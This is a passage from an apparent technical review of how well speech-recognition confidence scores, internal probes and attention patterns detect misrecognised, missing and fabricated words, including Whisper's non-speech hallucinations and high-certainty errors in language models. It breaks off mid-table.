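In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran 90 three-minute English recordings through Whisper and eight commercial services. They aligned the 810 transcripts with the correct text to get 394,348 word pairs, then flagged every word with a confidence score below a threshold as an error.

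| System | Word error rate | Mean best threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
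| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Roughly half of the flagged words were errors. That is much better than chance, since flagging words at random would give a precision close to the error rate. But roughly half of the errors were not flagged, so someone who corrected only the flagged words would miss them.

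These results also make the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1, which they could find only because they already knew where the errors were. A real tool has to set its threshold in advance. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70 but had a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts, so any fixed value would be wrong for many of them.

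Confidence was more useful for comparing whole transcripts than for flagging errors in single words. The rank correlation between a transcript's mean confidence and its word error rate ranged from −0.42 for AssemblyAI to −0.88 for IBM. With most of these systems, an editor could use mean confidence to decide which recordings to check first.

Whisper's flags were less accurate than an AUC of 0.83 suggests. In a 1,000-word transcript with 80 wrong words, that AUC means a wrong word scores higher, on average, than 17% of the 920 right words, or about 156. At Whisper's precision and recall, a tool would flag 43 of the wrong words and 47 right ones. Those 47 false alarms are only 5% of the right words, so they hardly affect the AUC, but they make up more than half of the flags.

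The area under the precision-recall curve shows the problem more clearly, because a random score gets only the base rate. On the Google voice searches, softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.873 but a precision-recall area of 0.280. The base rate depends on which class the curve is for. Jia and Van hamme report an area of 0.996 for softmax confidence on audiobooks, but their curve is for finding correct words. About 95% of the words were correct, so a random score would get about 0.95.

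*Pisets* reports its result in a form closer to what an editor would see. Bondarenko and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on seven Russian lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes each. Marking the roughly 5% of words with the lowest confidence scores caught 35% of the errors, not counting words that Whisper had missed. The word error rate was about 9%, so at most about 65% of the marked words were wrong. The researchers also tried marking words where Whisper disagreed with a second recogniser, or with its own transcript of a slowed-down recording, but neither method was reliably better than using Whisper's token probabilities.

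### Trained estimators on unfamiliar speech

A trained estimator can give more realistic scores without ranking words any better. Jia and Van hamme built a very small one that uses five features of each word, including its score, its rank and its number of tokens. They trained it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and tested it on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Their recogniser was trained only on audiobooks, and its word error rate was 4.6% on LibriSpeech and 45.8% on Common Voice.

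| Test speech | Word score | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Softmax | 0.931 | 1.7% |
| LibriSpeech | Estimator trained on LibriSpeech | 0.899 | 0.4% |
| Common Voice | Softmax | 0.792 | 23.8% |
| Common Voice | Estimator trained on LibriSpeech | 0.778 | 18.6% |
| Common Voice | Estimator trained on Common Voice | 0.891 | 2.3% |

The estimator improved calibration on audiobooks but made discrimination slightly worse. It was badly miscalibrated on Common Voice until it was retrained on 20,000 clips from that collection. A hospital or court would probably need its own labelled recordings to use such an estimator.

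*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence by using Whisper itself as the estimator. The fine-tuned model takes a recording and a finished transcript and gives each word a confidence score. The paper compares it with a conventional confidence estimation module on Common Voice, the in-domain test, and on eight out-of-domain sets. The smallest version of Whisper, about the size of the module, did about as well in-domain and better on the other eight sets. The large version did better than the module on every set. Whisper's varied training data may explain its better results on unfamiliar speech. However, running a second large model requires more computation.

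Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026), in *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, measured sudden dips in confidence between neighbouring tokens, a feature they call Local Confidence Drop. The invented "Dr Hathaway" would produce such a dip, because the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.15 at "Hath", but a rare real surname could too. They combined the feature with other information about context in a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, the classifier reached an average precision of 0.64 and consistently beat the baseline. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve in one number, so it also depends on the base rate.

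The result is better read as evidence about errors in general, although the title refers to hallucinations. The abstract describes the classifier as an error detector, then draws a conclusion about hallucinations without separating invented words from misheard ones. Aligning a transcript with the correct text, the usual way to label errors, would not separate them either. An invented phrase in a silence shows up as inserted words, but one in place of real speech shows up mostly as substitutions, as misrecognitions do.

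### Noise and newer recognisers

Noise makes Whisper less accurate, but its confidence doesn't fall enough to match. According to *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025), at low signal-to-noise ratios 10% to 20% of tokens were wrong but had confidence scores above 0.7. A tool that flagged only tokens scoring below 0.7, the average of Whisper's best thresholds in the nine-system test, would miss all of these errors.

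In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming, a current recogniser that transcribes people as they talk, on meetings and dinner parties recorded by distant microphones. Close microphones recorded the same conversations, and the researchers counted a token as wrong only if the recogniser's transcript of the close recording corrected it. This leaves out errors that clearer audio would not fix, such as a confusion between two words that sound alike.

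On AMI, a set of recorded meetings, 21.5% of the tokens were wrong by this measure. A score based on the entropy of the recogniser's output detected them with an average precision of 38.7%. With the threshold set so that 70% of flags were right, the score caught only 4% of the wrong tokens on AMI and between 6% and 19% on the other three sets.

The paper's trained scorer uses the recogniser's internal states as well as its probabilities. At the same precision, with three in ten flags being false alarms, it found 32.5% of the wrong tokens on AMI and 49.4%, its best result, on CHiME-6, a set of dinner party recordings. On DiPCo, which also records dinner parties but has only 0.7 hours of training audio, it found 10%, slightly less than entropy did. A version trained on CHiME-6 found 24.4% on DiPCo.

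These figures come from one openly available recogniser. No published measurements seem to cover the 2026 commercial services on the scale of the nine-system test, and the services may have changed their models or scores since that test. Evidence on word confidence is also limited for recognisers built on large language models. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), for example, uses the way such models distribute attention over the audio and text, rather than word confidence, to look for fabrications.

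### Words that are missing

Confidence scores cover only the words a recogniser outputs, so a dropped word has no score. If a patient says "I am not allergic to penicillin" and the recogniser drops "not", every word in the transcript was spoken and could justifiably score 0.99.

Evaluations usually leave out deleted words. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 of them, roughly 18% of all errors as estimated from the systems' average word error rate. Jia and Van hamme also left out deletions, as did Bondarenko and colleagues. The recall figures in all three studies therefore cover only errors that a flag could have marked, and recall over all errors would be lower.

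Confusion networks can represent missing words. If some paths through the lattice have no word in a slot, Mangu and colleagues assign the total probability of those paths to an empty word, which becomes one of the candidates for that slot. An interface could use this to show that a word might be missing and what it might be. A single sequence of token probabilities has no entry for an omitted word.

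Selecting transcripts by high confidence can favour those with missing words. Ragni and colleagues used a Swahili recogniser built for telephone calls to transcribe 500 hours of radio, then trained a new recogniser on the quarter of the transcripts with the highest confidence scores. On broadcasts, the overall error rate fell from 43.7% to 42.0%, but the rate of deletions (missing words) rose from 19.0% to 25.5%. They also trained a network to predict where words were missing. Across three languages, its AUC was 0.73 to 0.74 for detecting a deletion before the next word, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for detecting wrong words.

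In their work on deletion prediction, Qiu and colleagues estimated the number of missing words in each gap, including the gaps before the first word and after the last. Adding up the estimates gives a predicted word error rate for a transcript of $L$ words:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{WER}}=\frac{\hat D+\hat I+\hat S}{L+\hat D-\hat I}$$

where $\hat D$, $\hat I$ and $\hat S$ are the expected numbers of deleted, inserted and substituted words. The denominator estimates how many words the speaker said.

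Training on deletions and on whole-utterance accuracy also changed the scores of words near a deletion. In one example, the recogniser dropped the street name "Upsal" and turned the next word, "at", into "absolut". The extra training lowered the estimator's confidence in "absolut" from 0.62 to 0.24, but it also lowered the score of "PA", a correct word at the end of the address, from 0.99 to 0.88. The low score on "absolut" would at least point a reader to the right place, although it wouldn't show that a word was missing.

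Parashar and colleagues mark the gap more directly. For each token they estimate the probability $e$ of an error at the token or just before it, the probability $d$ that the error is a deletion, and the number $\ell$ of deleted words. The expected number of errors that a repetition would fix is then

$$m=e\,[(1-d)+d\,\ell]$$

With $e=0.6$, $d=0.5$ and $\ell=3$, this comes to 1.2 words. When a stretch of speech scores high enough, the system quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them.

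They simulated the replies with the close-microphone recordings. On AMI, the repetitions removed 16% of the word errors, but the burden was equivalent to about six interruptions a minute, with each repeated word counted as a twentieth of an interruption. Few people in a meeting would tolerate that. Someone checking a finished transcript could replay the same gaps instead, if the recording still exists.

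## Tests on fabricated transcripts

To test whether a score detects fabrications, researchers need to know which words are fabricated. With ordinary speech, someone has to listen to every recording to find out. Recordings without speech, such as silence, traffic noise or a piano piece, avoid this work because their correct transcript is empty. Every word a recogniser writes for them is fabricated.

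### Silence, noise and music

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech recordings. Most came from public collections of everyday sounds, after the researchers removed anything tagged as speech, singing or music. They also added synthetic noise and silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings.

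"Thank you" made up 25% of the fabrications and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Phrases such as "subtitles by the Amara.org community" suggest that Whisper learned much of this text from video subtitles. The particular sound had little influence on the words. When the researchers shortened or lengthened 200 of the recordings, fewer than a third of the fabrications matched the text from the original recording. Duration mattered more. Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions.

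Since the phrases recur, a list of them could serve as a simple flag. The most common one, "thank you", is also something people often say, so the researchers kept only phrases that a separate model of English rated as unlikely. This removed "thank you" from the list. They tested the list on speech clips joined to noise. Whisper's word error rate on these was 104.8%, which can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error. Deleting loops and listed phrases reduced the rate to 17.1%. Cutting out the noise beforehand with a voice activity detector, a separate program that finds speech in a recording, reduced it to 8.0%. Using both methods reduced it to 6.5%.

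Other tests of the same model found much higher rates. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3 produced words on 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. It produced some output on every clip, even if only a full stop. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the recordings, the settings and the definition of an empty transcript. Newer recognisers have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text on 25.2% of a set of noise recordings.

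### Whisper's built-in signals

Whisper's software calculates three numbers for each segment of up to 30 seconds. The average log probability measures how confident the decoder was in its tokens. The compression ratio compares the length of the text before and after data compression, and it rises when a phrase repeats. The no-speech probability is the probability the model assigns to its "no speech" token. If a transcript looks poor by these measures, the software decodes the segment again with more randomness.

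The software also uses two of the numbers to decide whether to discard a segment's text. It discards the text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.0 (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). An average of −1.0 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.37, which a fluent fabrication can easily exceed. Suppose Whisper writes "Thank you" over silence and gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their average log probability is −0.40, so the software keeps the text even if the no-speech probability is 0.99.

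Aparin and colleagues applied this rule to 26,963 test clips from collections of noise and everyday sounds. It let text through for 73% of the clips with Whisper small and 87% with large-v3. Some clips in one of the collections contain voices or music, but removing them only lowered large-v3's rate on that collection from 75.0% to 73.6%. The researchers report that Whisper often fabricates text with high confidence while giving a low no-speech probability. Such text meets neither condition for being discarded, so lowering just one of the two thresholds would not help.

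### The end-of-transcript margin

Whisper can also leave a segment blank by choosing the end-of-transcript token before it has written anything. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, examined how close it comes to doing so. They define a margin

$$m = z_{\mathrm{EOT}}-\max_t z_t$$

where $z_{\mathrm{EOT}}$ is the decoder's raw score for the end-of-transcript token and the maximum is over all tokens that would add text. The transcript ends if $m$ is positive. If the end token scores 5 and the best word scores 9, the margin is −4 and Whisper writes the word.

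The researchers used 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech, some of it noisy or overlapping. They trained a probe on the decoder's internal state just before the first word. From the first decoder layer onwards, the probe separated the two kinds of clip with an AUC of 1.00 in all six sizes of Whisper. The raw score for the end token also separated them, with an AUC of 0.835 in Whisper small and 0.999 in large-v3.

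Even so, Whisper small wrote words on 96.2% of the clips without speech, and large-v3 on 77.0%. The margin was higher on average for non-speech than for speech, but it was still below zero, and the decoding rule did not use the difference. When large-v3 fabricated a transcript, its margin at the first position averaged −4.9. Because a difference in raw scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a margin of −4.9 means the leading word was about 130 times as probable as stopping.

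The perfect AUC probably overstates how well such a probe would work elsewhere. All the speech came from one collection, FLEURS, and the other sounds came from different ones. The cross-validation did not keep collections apart, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collection as well as the presence of speech. Detecting speech is also easier than detecting fabrications. When Aparin and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's encoder to predict which non-speech clips would get past the built-in filter, the probes averaged AUCs of only 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test set.

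A better threshold would help with clips that contain no speech. For Whisper small, Borodin and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected at most 10% of the speech clips. Used alone, the no-speech probability left text on only 4.3% of the non-speech clips, compared with 1.3% for a voice activity detector and none for a probe. They chose the thresholds using the same clips on which they reported results, so results on new recordings would probably be worse.

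### The cost in deleted speech

The simplest way to make Whisper stop more readily is to add a constant $b$ to the score of the end token. Whisper then writes nothing whenever $m>-b$. With $b=5$, the margin of −4 in the example becomes +1 and the word disappears. In Whisper small, this setting cut the share of non-speech clips for which the model wrote words from 96.2% to 24.3%, but the model wrote nothing for 7.4% of the speech clips. Retraining the part of the model that scores the end token cut the share to 0.2%, but the model then wrote nothing for 67.7% of the speech clips.

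Borodin and colleagues then finalized their methods and tested them on 600 new clips, half of them speech. The retrained version of Whisper small produced words for 3.3% of the non-speech clips, compared with 91.7% for the original. But it also omitted 33.05 words per minute of speech, up from 1.58. It returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of clips with heavy noise and 38.7% of clips with accented speech.

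To compare the two kinds of harm, the researchers calculate a cost

$$C_\kappa=F+\kappa D$$

where $F$ is the number of fabricated words per minute of non-speech audio, $D$ is the number of deleted words per minute of speech, and $\kappa$ is the weight on deletions. The original model has $F=32.5$ and $D=1.6$. Adding 5 to the end token's score gives $F=10.1$ and $D=17.6$. The two costs are equal at $\kappa\approx1.4$, and above that the original model is better.

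The weight must also reflect how much of a recording is speech. If 90% of it is speech and a deleted word does as much harm as a fabricated one, $\kappa$ is 9. The weighted error is then about 47 for the original model and 169 for the modified one. The speech in this test was harder than usual, which increased deletions, but a setting that does very well on silence can still make ordinary transcripts worse.

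Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a version of Whisper that other developers had trained further on Malay speech and on sounds without speech. This version wrote words on only 9.3% of the non-music sound clips. But when someone actually said one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for OpenAI's model. To fix this, Zolkepli trained models on both sounds without speech and synthetic recordings of a voice saying these phrases. The best of these models wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

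Flagging a segment does less harm than deleting it, because a reader can still check the text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* recommends flagging uncertain segments. Its method removes a component of the decoder's internal state that is associated with fabrication, which raises the no-speech probability. When applied only to clips that might lack speech, the method cut the average share of non-speech clips with text from 31.3% to 3.7%. It also rejected 0.4% to 10% of clean audiobook clips, depending on the model and test set, and flagging those clips for replay instead would preserve their words.

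In long recordings, an outside check worked better than changing the model. Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper turbo on 40 recordings that mixed speech with gaps. The original model invented 62.0 words per minute of gap and had a word error rate of 7.4%. Retraining the end token's score reduced the invented words to 27.6 per minute but raised the error rate to 21.1%. When they used a voice activity detector to cut the recording into speech regions and transcribed each region separately, the model invented 4.7 words per minute and had an error rate of 4.5%. Muting the gaps without cutting them out raised the invented words to 81.2 per minute.

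### Fabrications in real speech

Borodin and colleagues left out fabrications mixed with genuine speech because these can't be labelled automatically. *HALAS*, a hand-marked collection of earnings-call clips, covers this case. Barański and colleagues ranked 57,390 segments by how much the seven recognisers' transcripts disagreed and took their 3,611 clips from the top. The annotators worked from the audio rather than the supplied reference transcripts, which they often found to be wrong.

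Between 21.4% and 43.8% of the transcripts contained a fabrication or a loop, depending on the recogniser (23.8% for Whisper large-v3). Many of the fabrications were harmless fillers, but GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to grade them, classed more than a quarter as severe even for the recognisers that mostly produced minor ones. Some fabrications appeared in transcripts that a reader would have little reason to distrust, because they were otherwise almost perfect, with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words.

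*From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, a companion study by the same group, compares ways to detect large-v3's fabrications. A classifier that used Whisper's three built-in signals reached an F1 of only 23.6%. According to the paper, these signals cannot distinguish fabrications from the general effects of poor audio. Noise can lower the average token probability without causing a fabrication, and a fabricated "okay" may barely lower it.

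Measurements of the text did better, but only when the researchers had the correct transcript to compare it with. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 62.8% when given word error rate, similarity of meaning and other comparisons with the correct text, but only 37.7% without them. The most useful measurement that did not need the correct text was the number of characters per second, with an AUC of 0.68, since invented text can be too long to have been spoken in the time available. Checking for commonly fabricated phrases had an AUC of just 0.54, which rose to 0.78 when the check ignored phrases that also appeared in the correct text.

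Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. With the correct transcript in the prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored about 41%. The newer Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 49.3%, which rose to 58.7% when the prompt included Whisper's typical fabrications and ten worked examples. Without the correct transcript, the score fell to 32.8%. A judge that reads only the text has to rely on odd wording, which a plausible fabrication may not contain.

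Probes did not need the correct text. Barański and colleagues trained a simple one on the decoder's state at the end of the transcript, and it reached an F1 of 56.1% with three layers combined. The companion study used a small neural network that reads the decoder's states for the whole token sequence. One version reached an F1 of 65.5% and an AUC of 0.876 in five-fold cross-validation, and 62.1% and 0.850 on the separate test set. The paper's text gives 65.5% as a test result, but that figure matches its cross-validation table, so 62.1% is the better guide to performance on new clips.

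| Detector for Whisper large-v3 | Needs the correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three built-in signals | No | 23.6% |
| Language-model judge | No | 32.8% |
| Text measurements | No | 37.7% |
| Probe on the final decoder state | No | 56.1% |
| Probe on the whole sequence, test set | No | 62.1% |
| Language-model judge | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text measurements | Yes | 62.8% |
| Sequence probe and text measurements combined | Yes | 68.3% |

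The combined detector has the best score, with a precision of 71.0% and a recall of 65.7%. But it relies on output from the text classifier that uses the correct transcript, so it can't be used on a new recording. Of the detectors that a system could use to flag its own fabrications, the sequence probe is clearly the best.

The probe found two-thirds of the affected clips, while average confidence and the other two built-in signals were of little use, even though all of them come from the same model. It therefore seems likely that the probe caught some confident fabrications, whose tokens had ordinary probabilities. Neither study sorts its results by the confidence of the invented words, though, so the share is unknown. Some of these words may have had low probabilities that the clip average hid.

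Short fabrications were the hardest to detect. The companion study compared the probe with the best text classifier and the best language-model judge. All three caught the same 39% of fabrications, mostly inventions of several words, and missed another 12%, almost always a single added function word such as "was" or "the". The probe's recall rose to 75% on clips longer than eight seconds, perhaps because it had more of the sequence to work with.

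### Why silence is easier

On a silent clip, a detector only has to decide whether anyone spoke, because if nobody did, the whole transcript is wrong. In real speech, most of the words are genuine, and detecting speech doesn't show whether a particular "thank you" was spoken. The lists of common phrases for silence and for earnings calls overlap heavily, but somebody on a call may well have said one of the listed phrases.

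Cutting recordings down to the speech can also hide the problem. Zolkepli searched several speech collections for obvious failures, meaning long loops or words where a voice activity detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips in AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, and in 0.41% of clips in GigaSpeech, which has podcasts and YouTube videos cut down to the speech. Testing a fabrication detector only on well-cut speech therefore involves few fabrications of the kind that silence produces.

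Barański and colleagues measured the difference in difficulty directly by taking the simple probe trained on *HALAS* and running it on speech to which researchers had added non-speech sounds. Its F1 was 77.3%, compared with 56.1% on *HALAS*. Part of the gap may come from a different base rate and from the labels, because the artificial test counted every inserted word as a fabrication. Still, the probe did better on artificial data it had not trained on than on natural speech from the same source as its training data.

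These *HALAS* scores also do not show whether a detector can locate the invented words. The annotators marked exact spans, but both studies scored one decision per clip, so a probe gets full credit for flagging a clip even if it reacted to a misrecognition elsewhere in it. Someone checking the transcript then has to replay the flagged clip and compare every word, which is manageable for a few seconds of audio but much less so for a whole paragraph.

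### What happens when fabrications are rare

*HALAS* contains far more fabrications than ordinary transcripts do. The sequence probe's test results make it possible to work out how many of its flags would be right elsewhere. Let $\pi$ be the share of clips with a fabrication, $a$ the accuracy, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall. Missed fabrications make up $(1-r)\pi$ of all clips, and false alarms make up $r\pi(1-p)/p$. Together they are all the detector's mistakes:

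$$\pi\left[(1-r)+r\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right]=1-a$$

The probe had an accuracy of 87.7%, a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 66.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of the clips contained a fabrication. That is below the 22.6% reported for the *HALAS* test set, a figure that appears to be an average over all seven recognisers. The probe wrongly flagged 7.3% of all clips, or about 8.6% of the clips without a fabrication.

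At this base rate, flagging every clip would have a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 26%. That is slightly better than the 23.6% from Whisper's built-in signals, so as the study used them, the signals were no better than having no detector. They may still carry some information, since F1 depends on the threshold.

Now suppose that only 1% of clips contain a fabrication, which is close to the rate that Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper. If the probe's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be

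$$\frac{0.667\times0.01}{0.667\times0.01+0.086\times0.99}\approx0.07$$

Out of 10,000 clips, the probe would flag 67 of the 100 that contain a fabrication and about 850 of the other 9,900, so only 7% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%, a thirteenth of its measured value.

A precision of 7% might be acceptable to someone who audits recordings. Replaying the flagged clips, about 9% of the total, would find two-thirds of the fabrications, whereas replaying the same number at random would find about 9%. A doctor reading a note would find that precision much harder to accept, because thirteen out of fourteen flags would be false alarms.

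The true figure could be better or worse, because clear speech would probably cause fewer false alarms than the difficult *HALAS* clips, but fabrications in its transcripts might be harder to find.

### Attention in speech language models

Some newer recognisers connect an audio encoder to a large language model. At each step, the model's attention heads assign weights to parts of the audio and the text so far. These weights determine how much information each head takes from each part. In many heads, the weights move steadily forward through the audio as the model transcribes. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* describes an exception. While transcribing a European Parliament recording, the model Voxtral-3B invented a German sentence giving the floor to a "Herr Flack". As it wrote that sentence, one head's attention stayed near the start of the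 audio.

The paper turns such patterns into four measurements for each head. The most useful single one is the share of attention that goes to the audio:

$$\mathrm{AR}_t=\frac{A_t(\text{audio})}{A_t(\text{audio})+A_t(\text{text so far})}$$

where $A_t$ is the total weight on each part at step $t$. The others measure how similar the audio weights are from one step to the next, how widely they spread over the audio, and how widely the weights on the text spread. The researchers averaged each measurement over the transcript and trained a simple classifier on the results, so the detector gives one score per utterance, as on *HALAS*.

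Attention detected fabrications better than token probabilities did in transcripts of parliamentary speeches, about 3% of which contained a fabrication according to the paper's labels. For Voxtral, the share of attention on the audio gave an F1 of 0.64 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.67, compared with 0.42 and 0.44 for the average entropy of the tokens. The gain was smaller for a second model, Qwen-2-Audio, with an F1 of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

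The labels make these figures less certain. The researchers marked 1,950 transcripts by hand and found 142 fabrications. They then labelled the rest automatically, by adding word error rate to a score for differences in meaning and applying a cut-off. On the hand-marked transcripts, 97.9% of the fabrications this rule flagged were real, but it found only 44.3% of all the real ones. The rule is much more precise than the four-word rule that Sayed and colleagues tested. Still, the results mostly describe severe fabrications, and if a detector correctly flagged a milder one, it would usually be counted as a false alarm.

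The researchers also tried the detectors on CALLHOME, a collection of informal telephone conversations, without retraining them. The results depended on the model:

| Detector on CALLHOME | Actual fabrication rate | Share flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio, share of attention on audio | 21% | 67% | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2-Audio, average token entropy | 21% | 38% | 0.58 |
| Voxtral-3B, 75 heads per measurement | 16% | 27% | 0.55 |
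| Voxtral-3B, average token entropy | 16% | 16% | 0.55 |

For Qwen, a tool using attention would have flagged two-thirds of the utterances. The paper attributes this to the threshold, because the area under the precision-recall curve was about as high on the telephone calls as on the speeches. But a random score would get about 0.03 on the speeches and 0.21 on the calls, so with a similar area, the ranking was probably worse on the calls. The paper also finds that token entropy works better on noisy conversations, but its area may have risen there because fabrications were several times more common.

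Using fewer heads helped with transfer. A Voxtral detector with 99 selected features lost a little accuracy on the speeches but had the highest area of any attention detector on the calls, at 0.64. The detectors trained on transcription failed entirely when the models translated speech, flagging more than 80% of the outputs although only 5% counted as fabrications. Retraining on translations raised the area to 0.44 for both models, but recall stayed below 30%. The heads that mattered most were largely different for the two tasks.

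*NPUsper* (2026), a version of Whisper for mobile devices, compares each token's attention with that of the preceding word. A transcript follows the order of the speech, so the attention for a genuine word should move forward through the audio. The software treats a backward shift as a sign of fabrication and stops generating text. The rule needs no threshold or training labels, but it would miss a fabrication whose attention moved forward.

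A model that describes sounds in words can attend heavily to the audio and still invent sounds. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared the sounds that Audio Flamingo 3 described correctly in 495 clips with those it invented. The model's total attention to the audio was similar in both cases, although it could fall on different moments. For one clip, the model correctly described flowing water but also invented a bleating goat.

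The researchers then took the model's internal representations of the audio it had attended to and searched for ordinary text with the most similar representations. The nearest texts matched the description for the water but not for the goat. When the researchers silenced the audio the model had attended to for the goat, the next description left out both the goat and the water. Describing sounds is a different task from transcription, and averaging over several layers can hide differences between individual heads. Even so, the result suggests that a detector should check both how much attention the audio received and whether that audio supports the words.

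## Language models that are wrong with high certainty

The studies of natural speech do not show how many fabrications a recogniser wrote with high confidence. This is easier to measure for language models, because researchers can ask thousands of questions with known short answers and look up the probability the model gave to each wrong answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used this approach to look for high-certainty hallucinations on questions that a model could answer correctly.

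### Errors on questions a model can answer

The researchers first tested which questions each model could answer reliably, using two general-knowledge collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They gave the model three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once choosing the most probable token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted an answer as known if the model's responses consistently matched the reference answer.

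The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction. One introduction was written as if by a child who wanted help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test where guessing was better than leaving a blank. They counted a reply as a new error if its first ten tokens did not contain the reference answer. They then removed synonyms, near-spellings and other doubtful cases, which made up 10% to 45% of the errors. Few errors remained; with the child introduction, Mistral 7B, a small open model, got 691 of about 19,600 known TriviaQA questions wrong, or 3.5%.

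The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways. The simplest was the probability of the answer's first token, not counting filler such as "The answer is". Later tokens tend to be nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong, as with the last two tokens of "Hathaway". The second was the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.50, the gap is 0.45 when the next token has 0.05, but only 0.01 when it has 0.49. The third was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers.

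To decide what counts as certain, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\bigl(\#\{\text{wrong, certainty}>t\}+\#\{\text{right, certainty}<t\}\bigr)$$

They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this step, which makes their hypothesis harder to support. Right answers naturally far outnumber wrong ones, and at that ratio the best threshold would be lower, so more errors would count as certain.

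Even so, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure. A stricter threshold would flag more of them, but it would also flag more correct answers, many of which had low certainty.

For example, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which was trained further to follow requests, could produce the reference answer, "Scholastic Inc", when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. When the question followed the child introduction, it answered "J.K. Rowling", with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

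Some of the other examples are less convincing. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a version of Google's Gemma switched from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Another supposed error gives "species richness", the standard term in ecology, as the measure of the number of species in an area, where the reference answer is "biodiversity". Mislabelled answers like these would tend to have high certainty because there are good grounds for them, so the true share of high-certainty errors may be somewhat lower than reported.

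### Testing whether the errors are noise

With hundreds of errors, a few might exceed any certainty threshold by chance. Simhi and colleagues tested this by comparing the high-certainty errors that followed the child introduction with those that followed the Alice and Bob introduction. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 100 questions with 44 in common have a similarity of 44/156, or 28%.

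They found that value for Mistral on TriviaQA, using first-token probability. When they drew 10,000 random subsets of the same size from all the errors, the average similarity was 5%. The certain errors overlapped more than expected by chance for every model, on both sets of questions and with all three measures.

This shows that high-certainty errors tend to recur on the same questions, but not that they are a separate kind of error, because the least certain errors also recurred more than chance. The similarity was higher for the most certain errors than for the least certain, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 in the base models and about 2 in the instruction-tuned models. The case for a distinct group of errors is therefore stronger for the instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use.

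In the experiment, the model consistently gave the right answer when asked plainly. When a system checks its own answers, rewording the question might therefore expose an error that repeated sampling of the same prompt would miss.

### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

The introductions in the first experiment were odd, and the researchers had chosen them to induce errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, a follow-up from October 2025, used 56 more ordinary prompts, including requests for help modelled on real conversations. People who rated a sample of the prompts judged them to be neutral. The paper sorts errors into four groups:

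| | High certainty | Low certainty |
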